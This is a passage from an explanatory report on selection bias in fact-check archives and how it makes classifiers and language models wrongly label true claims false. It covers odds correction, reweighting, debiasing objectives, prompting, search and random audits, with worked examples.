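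EM needs well-calibrated probabilities, and ordinary calibration may not be enough. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that a common method, temperature scaling, can leave a model predicting some classes too often on average. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that EM works best when the calibration also corrects this bias.

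Large language models pose an extra problem because nobody knows what share of claims they implicitly expect to be false. *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues, 2023) adapted models to a task's mix of classes using only unlabelled examples, and the adapted models did better than the originals. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tried a similar approach on Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a list of options. It used Jev's average prediction on a separate set of examples as the starting share for EM.

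When the mix of classes changed, EM significantly reduced Jev's calibration error on only two of five datasets, by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. The hate speech gain is small compared with Jev's error on that dataset, which was 27.9 points even before the mix changed. Recalibrating with labelled examples helped far more. None of the datasets contained fact-checks, so the size of the benefit for fact-checking is unknown.

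### When one ratio is not enough

A single ratio fails when fact-checkers select more heavily on some topics than on others. In the earlier example, the ratio was 10 for health and 2 for sports. Dividing both claims' odds by 5 gives the health claim a 46 percent chance of being false and the sports claim a 15 percent chance, but the correct figure for both is 30 percent.

Unlabelled claims may not reveal the problem. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) explains that if the labels change while the visible features stay the same, the change can't be detected from the features alone without some further assumption.

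*A generalized approach to label shift* uses EM to estimate a separate change in the base rate for each known group. The researchers tested this on intensive-care records. In the training data, the lung disease COPD affected 5 percent of patients in every age group, but in the test data it affected 75 percent of those over 60. Balanced accuracy was 50.8 percent with no correction, 62.6 percent when the correction used one base rate for everyone, and 79.6 percent when the rate depended on age.

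For fact-checks, the groups could be topics. A developer would have to choose the right groups, and the checked false claims on each topic would still have to resemble the unchecked ones. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a method that does not require naming the groups in advance, but it assumes that only the frequency of these hidden groups changes.

### Reweighting and balancing the training data

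Developers can make a similar correction during training by giving true claims more weight. The archive in the first worked example had 200 false claims and 80 true ones. Counting each true claim ten times gives a ratio of 800 true to 200 false, the same as among all claims in circulation. Lipton and colleagues train classifiers this way, using weights estimated from unlabelled data. But the archive still contains only 80 different true claims, and a model may memorise them instead of learning what true claims have in common.

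Balancing gives true and false claims equal total weight, or discards false claims until the numbers match. In FACTors, discarding would leave about 9,000 claims of each kind and remove about 97,000 false ones. Lipton and colleagues recommend collecting balanced training data when the future mix is unknown, because the model's output can be corrected later. Before that correction, the model's probabilities suit only a setting where half the claims are false.

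Neither method removes a misleading cue. In the earlier example, the word "secret" appeared in 63 percent of checked false claims and 10 percent of checked true ones. Changing the weight of all true claims does not affect those percentages. A classifier trained on balanced data would give a claim containing the word an 86 percent chance of being false. If half of all claims in circulation were false, the correct figure would be 75 percent.

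### Adding true claims without adding a new shortcut

Adding more true claims to the training data would help, and news sites have plenty. But if all the added true claims come from news agencies and all the false ones come from fact-checkers' archives, the source predicts the label. A model can then learn to recognise news prose, as the classifiers trained on ISOT did. It might accept a falsehood written like a Reuters report and reject a true claim written like a viral post.

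Zhou and colleagues recommend collecting articles from varied sources, labelling each article separately where possible, and testing on sources absent from training. Labelling whole outlets can also produce wrong labels. An accurate report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen counted as unreliable because it came from the *Daily Mail*, although the BBC published a very similar story. *Yesterday's News* (2024) finds that misinformation detectors deteriorate quickly on the kinds of new material they would encounter in use. It attributes this to the high cost of reliable labels, which keeps training datasets too narrow.

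Corrected claims avoid much of this problem. Each one keeps the topic of a false claim and any picture or video, so those features cannot predict the label. Corrected claims are also affordable to produce in large numbers. Rothermel and colleagues generated about 32,000 for VERITAS, of which about 17,000 passed their checks. The whole benchmark cost about $16,500, not counting time on their own computers.

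However, they built VERITAS for testing, and they warn that a fine-tuned model might exploit the wordy or unnatural phrasing of some corrected claims. The model would then learn the shortcut "sounds like a language model" instead of "sounds like Reuters." Rewriting the false claims too, as in the experiment proposed earlier, would reduce this risk.

A small experiment on FEVER suggests that matched examples can work. Thorne and Vlachos added about 700 examples from Schuster and colleagues' symmetric data, less than 1 percent of the training data. RoBERTa's accuracy on other symmetric examples rose from 78.3 to 87 percent, with no loss on FEVER itself. *ScienceJudge* (2026) uses a related method for scientific claims, learning typical reporting errors from labelled examples and using those errors to create new training claims.

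### Changing the training objective

Developers can also keep the original examples and change what the model gains by learning from them. Schuster and colleagues gave each FEVER example an extra weight, α, chosen so that no phrase in a claim would strongly predict a label. For each phrase, an algorithm calculates the weighted share of examples that have its most common label. It then looks for the weights that minimise

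sum of these shares over all phrases + λ × overall size of the weights,

where λ limits how large the weights become. During training, each example's error counts 1 + α times. A supported claim containing "did not" therefore counts for more, because most claims with that phrase are refuted. The weighting reduced the share of "did not" claims labelled "refuted" from 83 to 35 percent, close to an even split among three labels.

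The benefit was modest. BERT gained 3.3 points of accuracy on the symmetric pairs and lost 1.6 on ordinary FEVER pairs. An older model, ESIM, gained 3.4 points and lost 4.8. Some loss on FEVER is expected, because the giveaway phrases also predict the labels in its test data. The method misses cues spread across a text's style, and it would suppress a phrase even if that phrase really were more common in falsehoods.

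Another approach trains the main model alongside a deliberately biased one, such as a claim-only classifier. One version, called product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales them. If the biased model gives "refuted" a 90 percent chance and the main model gives "refuted" and "supported" equal chances, the combined probability of "refuted" is 90 percent. If the claim is indeed refuted, the error is small and the main model learns little from the example. If the claim is supported, the large error pushes the main model to use the evidence. After training, developers discard the biased model and use the main one alone.

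A second version, debiased focal loss, gives less weight to examples that the biased model already gets right. Thorne and Vlachos found that product of experts gave stable results across settings, while some settings of debiased focal loss lowered accuracy on both FEVER and the symmetric data. Both versions can also make a model less likely to learn useful knowledge, because a claim-only classifier may be right by using that knowledge rather than a shortcut.

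Developers can instead train the model to improve on the group of claims where it does worst. They might divide the training claims into four groups (disputed and true, disputed and false, undisputed and true, undisputed and false) and repeatedly give more weight to the group with the highest average error. A model that rejected every disputed claim would do badly on the disputed claims that are true, so training would concentrate on those. Someone has to record which claims are disputed, and the method works poorly if the most important group has only a few examples.

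Thorne and Vlachos tried a correction after ordinary training. They fine-tuned finished FEVER models on the 700 or so symmetric examples, which raised accuracy on similar examples but made the models forget some of what they had learned. To limit the forgetting, they used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing the model's internal settings:

penalty = sum over settings of (λ / 2) × importance × (new value − old value)².

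A setting's importance is an estimate of how much the model's performance on the original data depends on that setting. Retraining therefore penalizes changes to important settings and lets the others change freely.

| Training | BERT: FEVER | BERT: symmetric data | RoBERTa: FEVER | RoBERTa: symmetric data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| Symmetric examples mixed into FEVER | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
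| Fine-tuning afterwards | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

The penalty recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost on FEVER, but lowered accuracy on the symmetric data by one or two points. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to the symmetric data lacking one of FEVER's three labels, "not enough info". A set of corrected claims labelled only "true" and "false" could similarly teach a model to stop withholding verdicts.

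These results come from small, older models and from cues that annotators created. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) addresses related shortcuts in agents trained by reinforcement learning. It is still unclear how well any of these objectives would correct a large language model that treats disputed claims as false.

### Stating the base rate in the prompt

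Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it, but they can tell it what share of claims to expect to be false. Laubrock's tests on spotting AI-written texts showed that models tend to use such information badly. If the stated share of AI-written texts rises from 20 to 80 percent and nothing else changes, the odds that a text is AI-written should become 16 times as high.

In the six pretrained models, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.2 to 4 on average. In five of the six post-trained versions, they rose by a factor of 39 to 56,000. Naming the human share first in the prompt roughly halved the shift in one Gemma model's log-odds. Post-trained models gave more extreme odds in general, which explains part of the overreaction.

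Stating the base rate mostly moved the models' threshold and did not consistently change how well they could tell the texts apart. The same might happen with fact-checking. Telling a model that half the claims are true could reduce a lean toward "false" or turn it into a lean toward "true". Developers should therefore test the exact wording on labelled claims, or apply the odds correction outside the model.

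### Requiring evidence and allowing uncertainty

A system's instructions can require it to quote evidence against a claim before answering "false". This should stop it from rejecting a claim only because the search found nothing or because people dispute it. But Glockner and colleagues found that direct counter-evidence is often missing. A strict rule would therefore block most correct rejections unless it also accepted proof that a claim came from a source such as a satirical article. Models can also quote irrelevant text, as one did with the prank website React 365. No one has yet established how such a rule affects how often models wrongly reject true claims.

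The rule also needs an alternative to "true" and "false". *(Fact) Check Your Bias* reports that Llama 3.1, when asked directly for verdicts, answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half the claims. Withholding a verdict avoids serious mistakes but leaves many claims unresolved. On VERITAS, Claude Opus 4.6 put 62.2 percent of claims in the right category from memory, compared with 81.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude's error on true claims was less than half as large as Gemini's. Claude's scores were more cautious, so its mistakes were usually smaller.

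Allowing the answer "not enough evidence" does not correct the model's probabilities. VERITAS scoring gives a penalty of 4 for a reversed verdict and 1 for withholding one, so a model should answer "false" only if the chance of falsity is above 75 percent. A model calibrated on an archive with a selection ratio of 10 reaches that threshold when the actual chance is 23 percent. It would still label many probably true claims false, so the odds correction has to come first.

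### Improving the search

Search has the clearest measured benefit for current language models. In the VERITAS test described earlier, search cut the eight models' average error on true claims from 1.15 to 0.60 and barely changed their average error on false claims, though leaks past the date filter could explain some of the gain.

Rothermel and colleagues also tested DEFAME, a more elaborate system built for fact-checking, with three of the same language models. DEFAME did not improve on the ordinary search tool.

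| Model | Ordinary search: true claims | Ordinary search: false claims | DEFAME: true claims | DEFAME: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.161 | 0.202 | 0.440 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.371 | 0.173 | 0.507 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.277 | 0.438 | 0.491 | 0.441 |

All three models made larger errors on true claims with DEFAME than with ordinary search. Claude was nearly even with ordinary search but leaned clearly toward "false" with DEFAME, where its error on true claims was more than three times its error on false ones.

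## Changing which claims get checked and labelled

Correcting a model's odds, reweighting its training data and improving its search cannot supply verdicts on unchecked claims. The archive in the first worked example could have come from a stream in which 20, 50 or 71 percent of claims were false. Labelling even a small random sample of that stream would rule out most of those possibilities and provide examples of the dull, accurate claims that archives lack.

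### A random audit

A random audit starts with a defined stream, such as every English-language post that at least 1,000 people saw on one platform in one month. Researchers draw claims from the stream at random, investigate all of them and publish every verdict, including "true" and "not enough evidence". If they dropped the claims that proved true or were hard to settle, they would recreate the fact-check archive's bias.

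The 95 percent margin of error for the share of false claims is about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the share of false claims and *n* is the number of claims checked. If 20 percent of 400 claims are false, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. Halving it would take 1,600 claims. The size of the stream hardly matters, so 400 claims work about as well for a million posts as for 10,000.

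That is precise enough to make the odds correction usable. In the first worked example, an audit result of 20 percent, give or take 4 points, would put the selection ratio between about 8 and 13. If a model gave a claim an 81 percent chance of being false, the corrected figure would be between 25 and 35 percent. With the rough ratios of 5 to 95 calculated earlier, it could be anywhere from 4 to 46 percent. Researchers could also run the model on the audited claims and count its errors directly. The 320 or so true claims would show how often it rejects ordinary true statements.

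If each check took three hours, 400 claims would take one person about 30 working weeks. Researchers would have to draw more than 400 posts, because many contain only opinions or claims that nobody can verify.

### Random samples from social media

The closest existing project to a random audit covers six social networks in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) describes how a group of fact-checkers and university researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on health, climate change, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine. The team drew 500 posts for each network in each country, and professional fact-checkers labelled them. A post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000, so the results reflect what people see rather than everything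 that is posted.

Misinformation made up 25 percent of the sample on TikTok, 14.9 percent on Facebook, 10.6 percent on X and 1 percent on LinkedIn. The totals include unverifiable posts, such as opinions. Among posts that were either misleading or credible, the published figures imply that about 56 percent on TikTok and 98 percent on LinkedIn were credible. "Credible" is a looser label than a fact-checker's "true", but both figures are far above the 8 percent true share in FACTors, even though the team chose topics with a high risk of misinformation.

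The main weakness is how the team found the posts. Only LinkedIn supplied a random sample. On the other networks, the team found posts largely by searching for about 100 keywords per language, half of which were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam".

*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of keywords mattered in the project's first round, in spring 2025. Repeatedly redrawing the keywords and posts at random and recalculating the results widened the 95 percent interval for prevalence on TikTok from 17.9–22.6 percent to 12.6–25.5 percent. Correcting for labelling errors had less effect on the width of the intervals but moved some estimates, raising YouTube's from 6.8 to 8.3 percent. An audit would therefore probably gain more from a complete list of posts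 than from extra labels.

Amarasinghe and colleagues have released the labelled posts from that round, 11,835 after cleaning. A developer could already use them to test how often a model rejects credible posts. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misinformation in images and other media, describes a similar, earlier study in which Yang and colleagues labelled a random sample of political images from Facebook by hand.

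### Sampling rare topics more heavily

A simple random sample contains few claims on rare topics. If 500 of the 20,000 claims in a stream are about health, a sample of 400 will include about ten of them. If 40 percent of those were false, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the stream into groups and drawing from each at a chosen rate.

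| | Health | Politics | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the stream | 500 | 4,500 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Claims drawn | 100 | 150 | 150 | 400 |
| Chance of being drawn | 1 in 5 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 100 | |
| Weight of each claim | 5 | 30 | 100 | |
| False claims found | 40 | 50 | 23 | 113 |
| Estimated false claims in the stream | 200 | 1,500 | 2,300 | 4,000 |

In this example, 28 percent of the sampled claims are false, but this overstates the rate for the whole stream because the sample contains so many health and political claims. To correct for this, researchers weight each claim by the inverse of its chance of being drawn. Each health claim stands for five claims in the stream, and each claim in "everything else" stands for 100. The weighted estimate is 4,000 false claims out of 20,000, or 20 percent.

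Stratifying cuts the margin of error for health to about 9 points and raises the overall margin only from 3.9 to 4.6 points. It also lets a developer estimate a separate selection ratio for each topic, which is necessary if fact-checkers select more heavily on health than on sports.

The weights are correct because the researchers set the rates themselves, whereas nobody knows the rates behind a fact-checker's archive.

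### Checking what people ask about

Fact-checkers could instead answer a random sample of the questions people ask. A much larger share of the claims they checked would then probably be true. About half of the posts that X users asked Grok about were true, and in AmbiFC, which Thorne and colleagues built from search questions, supporting passages outnumber refuting ones two to one. Renault and colleagues, cited by Wack and Warren, counted more than 1.5 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity for fact-checks between February and September 2025, so there are plenty of questions to sample.

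However, people ask about claims they doubt, and seldom about ordinary facts or falsehoods they already believe. If 20 percent of all posts were false but half of the posts people asked about were, the selection ratio would be 4, lower than the 10 in the first worked example but still far from 1. The people who ask are not a random sample either. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research showing little overlap between the people who send suspicious content to different fact-checkers' tip lines.

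Choosing claims because people doubt them is not a problem if the model will be used on claims that are doubted in the same way. The developer of a chatbot could draw a random sample of the claims that users ask it to check, remove personal details and pay fact-checkers to label them. The proportion of true claims in that sample would be right for the chatbot, but not for a program that screens every sentence in a newspaper.

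### A second sample beside the archive

Researchers who already have an archive can collect a second sample in a different way and see whether their findings hold in both. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) did this in their Twitter study, *The spread of true and false news online*. Their main data covered about 126,000 rumour cascades, or chains of retweets that start from a single post. Six fact-checking organisations had investigated the rumours, and the false ones spread farther and faster than the true ones. But fact-checkers might have chosen unusual rumours, or drawn extra attention to the ones they checked.

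To test this, Vosoughi and colleagues ran a rumour-detection algorithm on 3 million English-language tweets from 2016. Three undergraduates investigated the rumours it found using simple web searches and labelled each one true, false or mixed. The students discarded any rumours that the fact-checking organisations had already covered. They did not know about one another, yet they agreed on 90 percent of the 13,240 cascades they investigated. Among the cascades they agreed on, the differences between true and false rumours were nearly identical to those in the main data.

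This is good evidence that fact-checkers' choices did not create the difference in how true and false rumours spread. It is much weaker evidence about how common false claims are, because the algorithm looked for rumours instead of drawing tweets at random. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) instead used posts that volunteers had chosen to check and found the opposite pattern, with misleading posts spreading less than the others.

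A similar comparison would be useful for AI models. If a model wrongly rejected many true claims from an archive but few from a random audit, its tendency to answer "false" would mainly affect claims that look doubtful. If it rejected many from both, it would also mislead people about ordinary news.

### Recording why a claim was chosen

Fact-checkers could make their existing work more useful by recording how they chose each claim. ClaimReview has no field for this, and there does not seem to be a public proposal to add one. Fact-checkers often have the information, as Rappler did for the airborne COVID-19 graphic. A useful record would include:

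- how the claim reached the fact-checker, for example through a reader's question, a platform's flag or a random draw
- how far it had spread by then
- its chance of being selected, if that is known
- the outcome, even if the fact-checker never published an article.

With these details, a developer could compare the share of true claims across sources and could also give the model some of the information that influenced which claims were selected, as Zadrozny recommends. Short records of abandoned investigations might be the most valuable addition. None of this would cover claims that fact-checkers never considered, so it could not replace an audit.

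### The objection that fact-checkers exist to limit harm

Fact-checkers could reasonably object that confirming ordinary claims is not their job. Full Fact (2026) describes its purpose as tackling the harm that misinformation causes, and Chuai and colleagues note that limited resources force fact-checkers to prioritise claims by potential harm and urgency. At the rate in the first worked example, 400 published checks chosen in the usual way would include about 286 debunks, while a random audit of 400 claims would find only about 80 false ones, many of them trivial.

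But an audit of four hundred checks would equal only about 0.3 percent of the fact-checks in FACTors, and the number of checks needed does not grow with the number of posts online. Auditors would have to repeat the audit from time to time because the results can change. Science Feedback's estimate for TikTok, for example, rose from about 20 to 25 percent between spring and October 2025.

Confirmations can also help readers who doubt true claims. Wack and Warren cite a four-country experiment by Aruguete and colleagues (2024) that found people more willing to engage with corrections framed as confirmations than as refutations. There is still little research on this, and a 2020 meta-analysis of fact-checking left out favourable verdicts because too few studies had tested them. The benefit to readers is also a stronger reason to answer their questions than to run a random audit, which would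 mostly confirm claims that nobody doubted.

The companies that train AI models would benefit most from an audit, so they could pay for it, including the extra staff. Fact-checkers could then support the audit while still choosing most of their claims by potential harm. To keep the results independent, the companies should not choose the audited claims, and the auditors should keep some labels private so that models cannot train on them.

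### Who could run an audit

Social media companies have the complete lists of posts that an audit needs, but they are unlikely to organise one because some are cutting back their support for fact-checking. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme, which had ten contracted partners. The journalism institute Poynter (2025) reported that similar arrangements in about 119 countries were unaffected at the time. But The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta is testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and may use them to replace professional fact-checking. Meta's Oversight Board wants the company to keep both.

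Such a change would also alter which posts get checked. On Instagram, Community Notes covered just 3 percent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*). Regulators can push companies to pay for more checks, but those checks may also focus on harm. *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an agreement the companies made under pressure from the European Union after nearly 100 people died at a Spanish border.

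Google has also dropped ClaimReview from its search results, though fact-checkers can still use the format. Poynter (2025) notes that ClaimReview is part of an open system and that some fact-checkers use it to provide information to chatbots. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* reports that more than 200,000 fact-checks have been made with it. Full Fact has suggested improvements to Schema.org, which promotes the format, so fact-checkers could also propose to Schema.org a field for why a claim was chosen. An audit would not depend on Google, because the auditors could publish their own data.

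The European study is the most promising model for an audit. It combined fact-checkers' expertise with university researchers' statistical skills, and the European Media and Information Fund funded it. The team requested data under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that gives researchers a right to some public data from large platforms. It asked all six networks for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, but five did not provide one. AI companies could sample the claims that users submit to their own chatbots without the networks' cooperation.
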